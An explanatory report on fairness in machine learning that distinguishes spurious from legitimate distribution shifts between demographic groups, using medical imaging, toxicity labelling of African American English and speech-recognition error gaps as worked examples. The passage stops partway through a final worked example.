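# Spurious and Non-Spurious Distribution Shift Between Demographic Groups, and What the Difference Means for Fairness Interventions

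## Background: models, groups and distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, for example "disease" or "no disease" to a medical scan. Developers build one by fitting a model to labeled examples. Classifiers often make more mistakes for some demographic groups than for others, and machine learning researchers have proposed many ways to close these gaps. But two gaps of the same size can have different causes, so a method that suits one may not suit the other.

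Two hypothetical classifiers detect a disease from scans, and each is right for 90% of men and 80% of women. In the first classifier's training data, most of the sick men were wearing a treatment device that shows up in the image, and the model came to rely on it. It therefore misses sick women, who seldom had the device. The second classifier's data had no such device, but the disease looks different in women because denser tissue hides part of it. Rebalancing the training scans so that the device is no longer correlated with the diagnosis should help the first classifier but does nothing for the second. A method that removes every difference between men and women could make the second worse, because the meaning of a faint shadow depends on the tissue around it.

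Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Fair Lunch* that different sources of bias in medical imaging datasets can look the same but need different repairs. Educational testing has an older version of the problem. According to the testing profession's 2014 standards, cited in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), it is often unclear whether groups score differently because they differ in what the test measures or because the test is biased, and both may usually contribute.

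### Inputs, labels and groups

In this report, X is the input, Y is the label, and A is the sensitive attribute, the recorded characteristic (such as sex, age or race) that defines the groups. In a chest X-ray task, X is the image, Y might be "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and A might be the patient's sex. Jones and colleagues also use Z for the patient's actual condition, which nobody observes directly. Y is a stand-in for Z, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a finding that software extracted from a radiologist's report, and it may be less accurate for one group than for another.

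*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes modern image classifiers as a feature extractor followed by a classifier. The extractor turns X into a list of numbers, the learned representation, and the classifier turns those numbers into a prediction. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, and they can encode a patient's sex or age even if the developers never supplied A, because the scan contains traces of both.

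Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. Averaging it can hide a small group's errors. A group that makes up 5% of the examples and has a 40% error rate adds only two percentage points to the overall error. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a feature that defines the class and one that merely accompanies it. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that once a model can confidently fit most examples using an easy feature, the loss on those examples tends to flatten out, leaving little signal for learning the feature that matters. The model then tends to overfit to the few exceptions. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used here for recognising blond hair, there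 are very few blond men, so models typically learn to use the fact that a face is male to predict hair colour. For ordinary training, Li and colleagues measured 92.4% accuracy overall and 50.5% on the worst combination of sex and hair colour.

### Distribution shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of input and label occurs. Distribution shift usually means that this distribution differs between the training data and the data the model is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a model that outlines brain tumours. Researchers train it on high-resolution scans from a 3-tesla machine, mostly of older patients, and hospitals then use it on scans from conventional 1.5-tesla machines, with patients of other ages. The two sets of scans differ in image quality, in the size and appearance of the brains,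 and in how often each type of tumour occurs.

The joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(X)·P(Y|X) and as P(Y)·P(X|Y), and this lets researchers say which part has moved. The survey by Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, gives everyday cases:

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays put, as when a population's economic circumstances drift over the years.
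- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays put, as when a disease is more common in one region than another.
- **Concept shift:** a conditional distribution changes, most often P(Y|X), as when a user's tastes change but the recorded profile does not.

The same comparison works inside a single dataset. If P(X,Y | A=0) differs from P(X,Y | A=1), there is a shift between groups. This can happen even when training and deployment data match perfectly, because a hospital may train and use a model on the very same population and still treat men and women whose scans differ. The two comparisons meet in one identity:

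P(X,Y) = Σₐ P(A=a) · P(X,Y | A=a)

Say a disease affects 10% of one group and 30% of another. A hospital that sees the groups in equal numbers finds it in 20% of its patients, while a hospital that draws 90% of its patients from the first group finds it in 12%, even though nothing has changed within either group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a difference in proportions between training and test data subpopulation shift. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in the group proportions, P(A), demographic shift, and a change in the link between group A and label Y dependence shift. Dependence shift matters a good deal for fairness because a model that has learned to guess the label from the group will make mistakes when the link weakens.

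### Measuring performance in each group

Most fairness measures are computed from counts, so one small example can illustrate nearly all of them. A model screens 100 patients from each of two groups. In group 0, it flags 36 of the 40 sick patients and 6 of the 60 healthy ones. In group 1, it flags 15 of the 20 sick patients and 8 of the 80 healthy ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
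| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the group where the model does worst | 90% in group 0 and 87% in group 1, so 87% |
| False negative rate | Share of sick patients the model misses | 4 of 40 (10%) against 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Demographic parity | The model flags the same share of each group | 42% against 23%, so it fails |
| Equalized odds | Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | False positives are 10% in both, but true positives are 90% against 75%, so it fails |
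| AUC | Chance that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one | At 0.9, nine such pairs in ten come out in the right order; 0.5 is guessing |
| Calibration | Scores match actual frequencies | Of 100 patients with a score of 0.7, about 70 are sick |

Many papers also report the gap in true positive rates alone, under the name equal opportunity. It is 15 percentage points here.

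Worst-group accuracy depends on how researchers define the groups. They often use a group for each combination of attribute and label, which makes the sick patients of group 1 the worst group in the example, at 75% accuracy. Waterbirds, a standard test with groups of this kind, is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the smallest combination of bird and background has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Li and colleagues found that ordinary training reached 88.8% accuracy overall on this dataset and 32.2% on the worst group.

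The measures can also conflict. Suppose an improved model finds 18 of the 20 sick patients in group 1 instead of 15. Equalized odds now holds exactly, with 90% true positives and 10% false positives in both groups. But demographic parity still fails, because the model flags 42% of group 0 and 26% of group 1. A flagged patient is also more likely to be sick in group 0 (36 of 42, or 86%) than in group 1 (18 of 26, or 69%). These differences arise because the disease is twice as common in group 0.

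Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best attainable value of a performance measure typically changes when the data distribution changes. If the groups' distributions differ, a model that predicts as well as possible for each group will not in general perform equally well on all of them, so an accuracy gap is only a reason to look for a cause.

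### Reading a causal graph

Much of the work on group differences uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Jones and colleagues teach the rules with four variables: age, smoking, bladder cancer and deafness. An arrow from smoking to bladder cancer means that changing how much people smoke would change how many get bladder cancer. Arrows also run from age to bladder cancer and to deafness. Leaving out an arrow is an assumption too, so this graph, which has no arrow between age and smoking, assumes that neither directly affects the other.

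Age is a shared cause of deafness and bladder cancer. Deaf people have a higher rate of bladder cancer than hearing people because they are older on average. Among people of the same age, the association disappears. If 3% of 80-year-olds had bladder cancer, the rate would be 3% among both deaf and hearing 80-year-olds. Cancer and deafness are therefore conditionally independent given age, meaning that once we know someone's age, knowing whether they are deaf doesn't help predict whether they have cancer. In symbols: P(cancer | deafness, age) = P(cancer | age), or cancer ⊥ deafness | age.

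Selection, by contrast, creates an association where there was none. Age and smoking are unrelated in this imaginary population, but a researcher who studies only bladder cancer patients will find them linked. A young patient lacks one of the two causes, old age, so smoking becomes more likely. Medical datasets often involve similar selection. Castro and colleagues point out that doctors order a biopsy only for skin lesions that look suspicious, so a set of images with biopsy results does not represent skin lesions in general. In their classification, purely random selection does no harm, selection on the image alone or the label alone distorts one part of the distribution, and selection on both can produce an association between image and label that the wider population lacks.

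For images, Jones and colleagues split X into X_Z, the features that the disease causes, and X_A, the features that reveal the group. In the simplest graph, Z points to X_Z and to Y, A points to X_A, and nothing connects the two parts. The group features are then useless for diagnosis once the disease features are known (Y ⊥ X_A | X_Z). A path from A to the disease, to its appearance or to its label breaks this independence. Ordinary training then rewards a model for using the group features, whether or not anyone would approve of the path.

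### Remedies, and groups that are merely rare

Remedies fall into three broad categories. Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others, or repeats them more often. Data collection adds new examples, usually from the group that fares worse. Other methods change the group information available to the model, either by removing traces of A from the representation or by including A as an explicit input.

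Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, tell a story about two engineers that shows how the choice can go wrong. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague's model rates few women as suitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because his labels are human ratings, and more ratings from the same source repeat the same pattern.

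Only the first engineer's problem was under-representation. A group is under-represented when it supplies few of the training examples, meaning that P(A) is low for that group. A shift between groups is a difference in P(X,Y | A), so a group can make up 2% of a dataset while having the same distribution as everyone else. Yang and colleagues likewise distinguish "attribute imbalance", where some attribute value is rare, from spurious correlation, where an attribute correlates with the label in training but not in testing.

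Suresh and Guttag note that a model is likely to be less reliable for a small group even when it is trained on a perfectly random sample. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of that sample, so the model has fewer examples of it to learn from. But if the relation between X and Y is the same in both groups, the model also learns most of what it needs for the minority from the majority's examples.

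Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how underrepresentation affects the gap in true positive rates between groups. They randomly deleted 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group's training examples and left the test data unchanged. The gap widened significantly in only two of eight pairings of dataset and attribute. In one of those, a chest X-ray dataset, removing all the women from the training data widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.06. Corrupting the labels had a much larger effect. On the same X-rays, the gap reached 0.09 when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the women's positive scans as negative, and 0.48 when they relabelled all of them. Most of the datasets were tables of personal records, used with fairly simple models, so the result may not fully carry over to large image models. However, Alloula, Jones and colleagues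 (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found something similar with neural networks. Patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the X-rays used to train their starting model, but giving those patients a larger share of the later training data did not reduce the model's loss on them.

Representation is still important. Rolf and colleagues (2021) found in *Representation Matters* that under-representation can limit accuracy both for a group and for the whole population, but they cautioned that a better model or better features may sometimes be a better solution than more data. Ordinary users also seem to consider representation when they judge performance gaps. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), participants were more likely to attribute a group's higher performance to an easier task when that group had less training data, and did not automatically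 accept it as fair when the group had more.

In practice, groups that are rare in the training data often also differ from the groups that are common in it. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of the photographs come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in those from North America and Western Europe. Pictures from Pakistan and India are scarce in the training data, but wedding clothes also vary between countries, and counting images by country cannot separate these two explanations.

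## What makes a difference between groups spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, and they go together by chance or because a third thing causes both. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found that only 12 relied on causality. Most gave other reasons for objecting to a correlation, and some gave several.

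| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Using it does harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person doing the task would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

In simple cases these objections all apply at once. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise a metal token in the corner of chest X-rays. Technicians place the token on the patient, and its position varies slightly between hospitals, so it helped the model estimate how common pneumonia was where the scan was taken. The token neither causes pneumonia nor results from it, no doctor would use it to make a diagnosis, and a model that relies on it may misdiagnose patients at a new hospital. Differences between demographic groups are rarely so simple, and whether one counts as spurious can depend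 on the definition used.

### Competing definitions

Under the causal definition, a correlation is spurious if neither the feature nor the label causes the other, even indirectly. Bell and Wang use the moon to show that such a correlation can still be useful. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the brightness would not change the tides, so their correlation is spurious by this definition, but a model could still predict tides from moonlight fairly well.

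The causal definition is too strict for medical diagnosis. In the graph from the previous section, the patient's condition Z causes both the visible signs X_Z and the recorded label Y. For example, a tumour causes both a shadow on a scan and a positive biopsy. The shadow does not cause the positive biopsy, so the definition taken literally would make the shadow a spurious feature. To avoid this, somebody has to decide that the task is about the tumour and that its effects count as evidence, because the graph alone does not determine this.

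Under the most common definition, a correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but not in the target setting, meaning the population and conditions in which the model has to work. For a feature V and label Y, this means P(Y | V) differs between the two. Suppose 90% of patients with a certain treatment device are sick in the training data, compared with 20% at a clinic that fits the device as a precaution. The device is then a spurious feature for that clinic, but not for a hospital that uses it the way the training hospital did.

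Bell and Wang's main criticism of this definition is that researchers rarely say which target they have in mind. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so requiring complete stability would make every correlation spurious. Testing an image classifier on photographs from another city and testing it on photographs from another continent may lead to opposite conclusions about the same correlation.

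Formal definitions can hide the same gap. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. But an attribute that correlates with the label in the training data does predict it there. The definition makes sense only if "non-predictive" refers to some other dataset, or to an idea of what the label really depends on.

Relevance depends on the task, and often on the list of labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a kind of fish, that shows a person posing with their catch. The available labels include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler", so only the fish counts as relevant. Someone sorting a family album would probably care more about the person.

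Under the last definition, a correlation is spurious if a model should not use it, even if it predicts well. Online abuse often targets minorities, so a mention of a minority group is genuine and stable evidence that a comment is toxic. Bell and Wang accept that this correlation is not spurious in the ordinary sense, but a model that uses it will also flag harmless comments that mention those groups. They make a similar point about image generators. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men, but people may still object to a generator that draws only female nurses and male executives.

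All of these definitions concern the data and the target setting. Whether a model actually relies on a spurious feature is a separate matter, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, propose a way to measure it. Their example is a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the label depends on whether the digit is below five. They compare pairs of images. In some pairs the colours differ but the digit class is the same, and in others it is the other way round. For each kind of pair, they compute

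S = (share of pairs the model labels alike) − (share of pairs whose true labels are alike)

A model that uses only colour scores −1 on pairs with different colours, because it separates images that belong together. It scores +1 on pairs with different digits. Half the difference between the two scores is the "shortcut bias", which here is at its maximum of 1. The calculation requires true labels, so it cannot help when people disagree about the correct label.

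### The formal version in fairness research

Jones and colleagues count anything in the image that helps predict the group as part of X_A. This may include skin pigmentation if the groups are racial, or traces of different scanners if the groups are patients in different places. Jones and Glocker call a distribution unbiased if it meets the condition from the previous section, Y ⊥ X_A | X_Z, which means that the group features add no information about Y once the disease features are known.

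Suppose a shadow appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, whichever group they belong to, and 10% of each group is sick. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has a 31% chance of being sick (0.08 / 0.26). The group makes no difference, so the distribution is unbiased. Now suppose that 40% of group 1 is sick instead. For a patient in group 1 with the shadow, the chance becomes

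(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

In group 0 it is still 31%. Any feature that reveals the group now improves the prediction, so the distribution is biased in the technical sense.

This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the data. Perhaps group 1 is older, and age really does raise the risk. Or perhaps healthy people in group 1 have trouble getting an appointment and are missing from the dataset. The calculation is the same in both cases. Jones and colleagues therefore say that using group information is not always inappropriate. Their criterion identifies the differences between groups that matter for prediction, but someone must then judge which are spurious. The criterion does not cover errors from poor training, which can make a model treat groups unequally even when the data are unbiased.

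### One dialect, two tasks

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own regular grammar and pronunciation. It is common among African Americans, though many do not use it all the time and some other people also use it. Its features are a misleading cue for a program that flags toxic comments, but a program that transcribes speech has to interpret them correctly.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that online workers had labelled for toxicity. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. African American English (AAE) correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35), and classifiers trained on these labels learned the correlations. The classifier trained on the first collection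 flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that workers had not considered offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English. But its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), so an audit of accuracy alone would have wrongly concluded that the classifier treated white-aligned tweets worse.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether the problem lay in the tweets or the labelling. They asked new workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. AAE tweets averaged 0.55. When the instructions pointed out the dialect, or asked workers to consider the author's likely race, the average fell to 0.44. The tweets were the same, so the original ratings depended at least partly on how workers read them. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have lowered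 their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

These results pose a problem for the causal definition. If workers react to the dialect itself, then dialect is one of the causes of the label. The correlation is also stable as long as similar workers label the test data. It is misleading only if the model is meant to predict something other than those workers' ratings, such as whether a tweet would offend the people it addresses. Sap and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. They add that checking this would require a deep understanding of the norms around profanity and toxic speech.

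Later research also points to the labelling. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) links high ratings of AAE posts to workers' scores on a scale of racist beliefs, and reports that the workers' own race had no effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 experiment in which Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. All five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for AAE. These classifiers are older than today's language models, so their error rates are weak evidence about current moderation systems. But a better model would not solve the problem by itself, because the more closely it fits the same labels, the more closely it will reproduce the workers' reaction to the dialect.

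Speech recognition is different because the correct output is what the person said. Researchers usually measure accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. On 206 pairs of identically worded short phrases, the systems still made about twice as many errors for Black speakers, so word choice could not explain the gap. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because their training data included too little speech from Black people.

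They also counted AAE features per word in a sample of recordings from each of the three places where they had interviews with Black speakers:

| Interview site | AAE features per word | Median error rate | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester, New York | 0.047 | 0.20 | Digital |
| Washington, DC | 0.088 | 0.31 | Digital |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 0.19 | 0.38 | Cassette tape |

Error rates rise with the density of African American English (AAE) in the speech. At the two Californian sites with white speakers, the median error rates were 0.18 and 0.15, close to Rochester's. But the site with the most AAE is also the only one where the interviewers recorded on tape. Koenecke and colleagues thought the use of tape was unlikely to affect their main results.

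Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, ran OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on the Princeville tapes and on 316 utterances by Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary. The error rate was 56% on the tapes and 29% in the film. The film is a small sample of different conversations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that recording quality accounts for part of what looked like an effect of dialect. That part is spurious for a phone assistant, because its users are not recorded on old cassette tapes. Recording quality cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the Washington recordings were digital and still had a far higher error rate than the Californian ones. Region may also contribute, since the Black speakers lived in the East and the white speakers in California. Scott, Liang and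 colleagues, in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, compared four ethnic groups within the Pacific Northwest and still found that errors were associated with particular differences in vowels.

Newer recognisers make fewer errors, but gaps between groups remain. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine. For the largest Whisper model, the rates were 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a more recent model, had the lowest error rate of the nine for Black speakers, at 8.5%, but its rate for white speakers was 2.8%. The study grouped speakers by ethnicity and not by dialect, so its results don't show how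 much of the gap is due to AAE. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, mostly on regional and second-language accents. The gap between standard and minority accents narrowed reliably on only two of eight datasets.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) gives the most direct evidence about the dialect itself. It examines two features of AAE in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. One is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and the other is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes'". Leaving out the verb had the larger effect on the error rate of the whole utterance, while dropping the consonant mainly led to mistakes in that one word. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made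 fewer errors overall, but the effect of the two features did not consistently shrink.

The sound "tes'" also shows a limit of dividing X into X_Z and X_A. It carries information about both which word the speaker said and the speaker's dialect. A system cannot discard the dialect information and keep the word information intact, because the way a word sounds depends on the dialect.

Researchers have accordingly treated African American English (AAE) in opposite ways. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a hate speech classifier to ignore signs of AAE. The classifier flagged a substantially smaller share of harmless AAE posts, with little effect on its performance otherwise. In speech recognition, *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a program that finds more AAE speech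 for training. The extra data cut the error rate on AAE by 7.7% and the gap with mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms.

### Fair and unfair paths

Jones and colleagues frame the choice in terms of causal paths. They call a path fair if the model should use the information it carries, and unfair if the model should ignore it, citing Chiappa's 2019 paper *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* for the distinction. One dataset can contain both. Suppose that doctors have diagnosed a disease in 20% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. Six of the ten points reflect a real difference in risk, and the other four arise because doctors are too quick to diagnose the disease in group 1. Without the unfair path, the rates would be 20% and 26%. A model fitted to the existing labels will predict too much disease in group 1, but requiring equal rates would remove the real difference in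 risk. In 2023, Jones and colleagues knew of no method for medical images that could handle both kinds of path at once.

To tell fair paths from unfair ones, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased deployment setting and asking whether a given path would still exist. If not, it is probably unfair. Their example is an old labelling policy under which doctors missed disease more often in some groups than in others. If the policy will not continue, a model should not learn from its effects. This test turns a question about fairness into one about distribution shift. The fairest model is the one that performs best on a real or hypothetical dataset with all the unfair paths removed.

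The proposal runs into difficulty when an injustice will continue. For example, a hospital might predict which cancer patients will live for another five years. Of its patients from a poor district, 60% do, compared with 75% of the others, because people in the district wait longer for a diagnosis. Nobody plans to open a clinic there. The link between district and survival is causal, stable and relevant to the task. But if the hospital uses the predictions to decide who gets a scarce treatment, the delay that lowered these patients' chances of survival will also make them less likely to be treated. A health authority using the same data on the same population to decide where to build a clinic, however, would want to know about this difference.

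The opposite can also happen, when a real causal effect disappears. Jones and colleagues describe doctors who diagnose osteoporosis from CT scans. Two patients with the same visible signs may get different diagnoses if their ages differ, because age affects which bone disease is more likely. Age is therefore a cause of the label, and Jones and colleagues consider this path fair. They warn that another hospital may use different criteria. If it diagnoses from the scan alone, a model that learned to adjust for age will make mistakes there. The age effect is then spurious for the second hospital in the sense of being unstable, but it would be strange to call it unfair, since it was causal and medically reasonable.

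Both cases depend on what "unbiased deployment setting" means. If it means the place where the hospital will use the model, then applying the proposal means forecasting conditions there, and any injustice that lasts long enough counts as fair. If it means the world as it ought to be, then the poor district's disadvantage is unfair. But describing that world requires already knowing which paths are unfair, so whoever describes the target setting still has to make the ethical choice.

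Jones and colleagues largely accept this. They call their test a "simplistic guide" and expect that hospitals will often need a medical ethicist to evaluate the paths. They think every method for reducing bias involves assumptions about which paths to keep, even if its users don't state them. They relate this to what Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) call the fundamental problem of causal fairness analysis.

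An ideal target setting also has a practical drawback. A model built for a world without the district's disadvantage would predict that the district's patients have a 75% chance of surviving five years, when only 60% of them do. That prediction may be a defensible basis for allocating treatment, but it is bad information for a patient deciding whether to have surgery.

Describing the target setting is still useful because it exposes the unstated assumptions behind fairness measures. Jones and colleagues suggest that when two measures conflict, each can be understood as assuming a different unbiased dataset. Equal opportunity compares predictions with the recorded labels, so it suits a setting where every path is fair and those labels are acceptable. Demographic parity does not use the labels, so it is more appropriate when unfair paths have affected them. The toxicity labels show the danger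 of choosing the wrong measure. A classifier that reproduced the workers' ratings perfectly would have no false positives or false negatives in either dialect, so it would satisfy equalized odds. It would still flag harmless AAE tweets whenever the workers had.

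## How groups can differ, and why the data cannot say which difference is spurious

To describe a target setting, someone has to judge which group differences will persist there, and that depends on how the differences arose. Jones and colleagues sort the possible causes by whether the path from the group in the causal graph leads to the disease, to the way the disease looks in the image, or to the label. For each, they give two medical examples, one in which a model should use the difference and one in which it should not.

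### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Two groups have a prevalence difference if the disease is more common in one than in the other. Age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans should take account of how old a brain looks. By contrast, a model that predicts biopsy results from pictures of skin lesions is trained only on people who can get to a dermatology clinic, and access differs between racial groups. The disease may therefore look rarer in one group than it really is. A model that learns this difference will diagnose the disease too often or too rarely where access is equal.

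Groups have a presentation difference if the same disease looks different in each group. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a model has to learn both appearances. In a contrasting example, two regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so one region's scans show more advanced disease. The scans also carry traces of each region's equipment. A model can therefore learn to interpret the same signs differently depending on the scanner, and it will make mistakes once both regions follow the same referral policy.

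Groups have an annotation difference if similar patients get different labels. This difference is legitimate in the previous section's example, where doctors consider a patient's age when they diagnose osteoporosis. It is spurious if a language model extracts labels for chest X-rays from radiologists' reports and is more accurate in English than in Spanish. X-rays from places where doctors write in Spanish then have more wrong labels, and an image classifier can learn to associate the scanners used there with those labels.

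According to Jones and colleagues, nobody could tell the two members of a pair apart using only the observed data. The categories are also broad. A presentation difference, in the sense used here, can come from a difference in anatomy, in how a disease manifests, or in scanner or protocol, and Castro and colleagues have a separate term for each.

### The same differences as distribution shifts

Pfohl and colleagues start from probabilities instead. They define four simple shifts between groups, each by what differs and what stays the same.

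| Shift | Differs between groups | Same in both groups | Independence | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How common each input is | The risk for a given input | Y ⊥ A given X | None |
| Outcome | The risk for a given input | How common each input is | X ⊥ A | Annotation difference |
| Label | How common the condition is | How sick and healthy cases look | X ⊥ A given Y | Prevalence difference |
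| Presentation | How sick or healthy cases look | How common the condition is | Y ⊥ A | Presentation difference |

Covariate and outcome shift apply when the input causes the label, as smoking causes cancer. Label and presentation shift apply when the label causes the input, as cancer causes a shadow on a scan. Real datasets can combine these shifts, and Pfohl and colleagues call the combinations complex shifts.

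None of the three kinds of difference corresponds to covariate shift, because under covariate shift a model does not need to use the group. Suppose one group smokes more than another, but smoking is equally dangerous in both. Cancer will be more common in the group that smokes more, but if a model already includes how much each person smokes, adding their group will not improve its predictions.

The other matches are only approximate. Label shift strictly requires that sick patients' scans look alike in both groups, and that healthy patients' scans do too. A chest X-ray usually reveals the patient's sex, so this can hold for the disease features X_Z but not for the whole image. Outcome shift covers two different situations. Doctors may label identical scans differently, or an unrecorded hazard, such as dust at work, may raise one group's real risk. In both cases, P(Y|X) differs between the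 groups. Missing labels can also create the appearance of such a difference. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that when labels are only selectively observed, the P(Y|X) in the records can differ from the true one.

### Why the best predictor performs unequally

Even the best possible predictor, which outputs the true probability of the label given its inputs, may perform better for some groups than for others. Pfohl and colleagues found no guarantee of equal performance in any of the settings they studied.

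Covariate shift is the simplest example. Suppose 70% of people with some risk factor and 10% of people without it develop a disease, whichever group they belong to. The risk factor is present in 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The most accurate rule is to predict disease for everyone who has the risk factor.

| Measure | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 64% | 88% |
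| False positive rate | 8% | 25% |

No model with the same information can be more accurate in either group. The gaps arise because the groups have different proportions of people with the risk factor. In both groups, the rule is right 70% of the time for people with the risk factor and 90% of the time for people without it.

Whether any measure stays equal depends on the shift and on whether the model receives the group as an input. For the best possible predictor, the guarantees are:

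| Shift | Without the group as an input | With the group as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | A given score means the same risk in both groups | A given score means the same risk |
| Label | True positive rate, false positive rate and AUC | A given score means the same risk |
| Outcome | None | A given score means the same risk |
| Presentation | None | A given score means the same risk |

Label shift is the only case in which equal error rates are guaranteed. If the sick look alike in both groups, a model that isn't given the group as an input produces the same distribution of scores for them, and likewise for the healthy. This holds even for a bad model. But a given score then means a higher risk in the group where the disease is more common. Adding the group as an input corrects the risks but makes the error rates unequal. This is an instance of a theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan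 and Raghavan, which *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) recounts: when an outcome is more common in one group than in the other, only a perfect predictor can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates. Accuracy and the F1 score, two of the most popular measures in medical imaging, also change with prevalence, as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out.

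For medical scans, leaving group membership out of a model's inputs may make little difference. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the scan reveals the group almost perfectly, a model that isn't given the group behaves like one that is. Even if that model is as good as possible and the disease looks the same in both groups, its error rates can differ between them just because the disease is more common in one.

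Pfohl and colleagues also ask what would explain a gap between groups. Under covariate shift, the gap disappears among people with the same inputs if the model doesn't use group membership or is the best possible model. Under label shift, it disappears among people with the same label if the model doesn't use group membership. Under outcome or presentation shift, neither comparison is enough, and the gap is sure to disappear only among people with the same score from the best group-aware model. Weighted evaluation, which counts some test cases more than others, can test whether the gap disappears under each comparison. Their simulations, with 50,000 training examples in each setting, generally agreed with the theory.

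### Two stories behind the same records

In this example, a clinic has records for 4,000 patients from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, one finding appears on the scans of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4.

| Patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with the finding | 640 | 320 |
| Sick, without it | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy, with the finding | 640 | 720 |
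| Healthy, without it | 2,560 | 2,880 |

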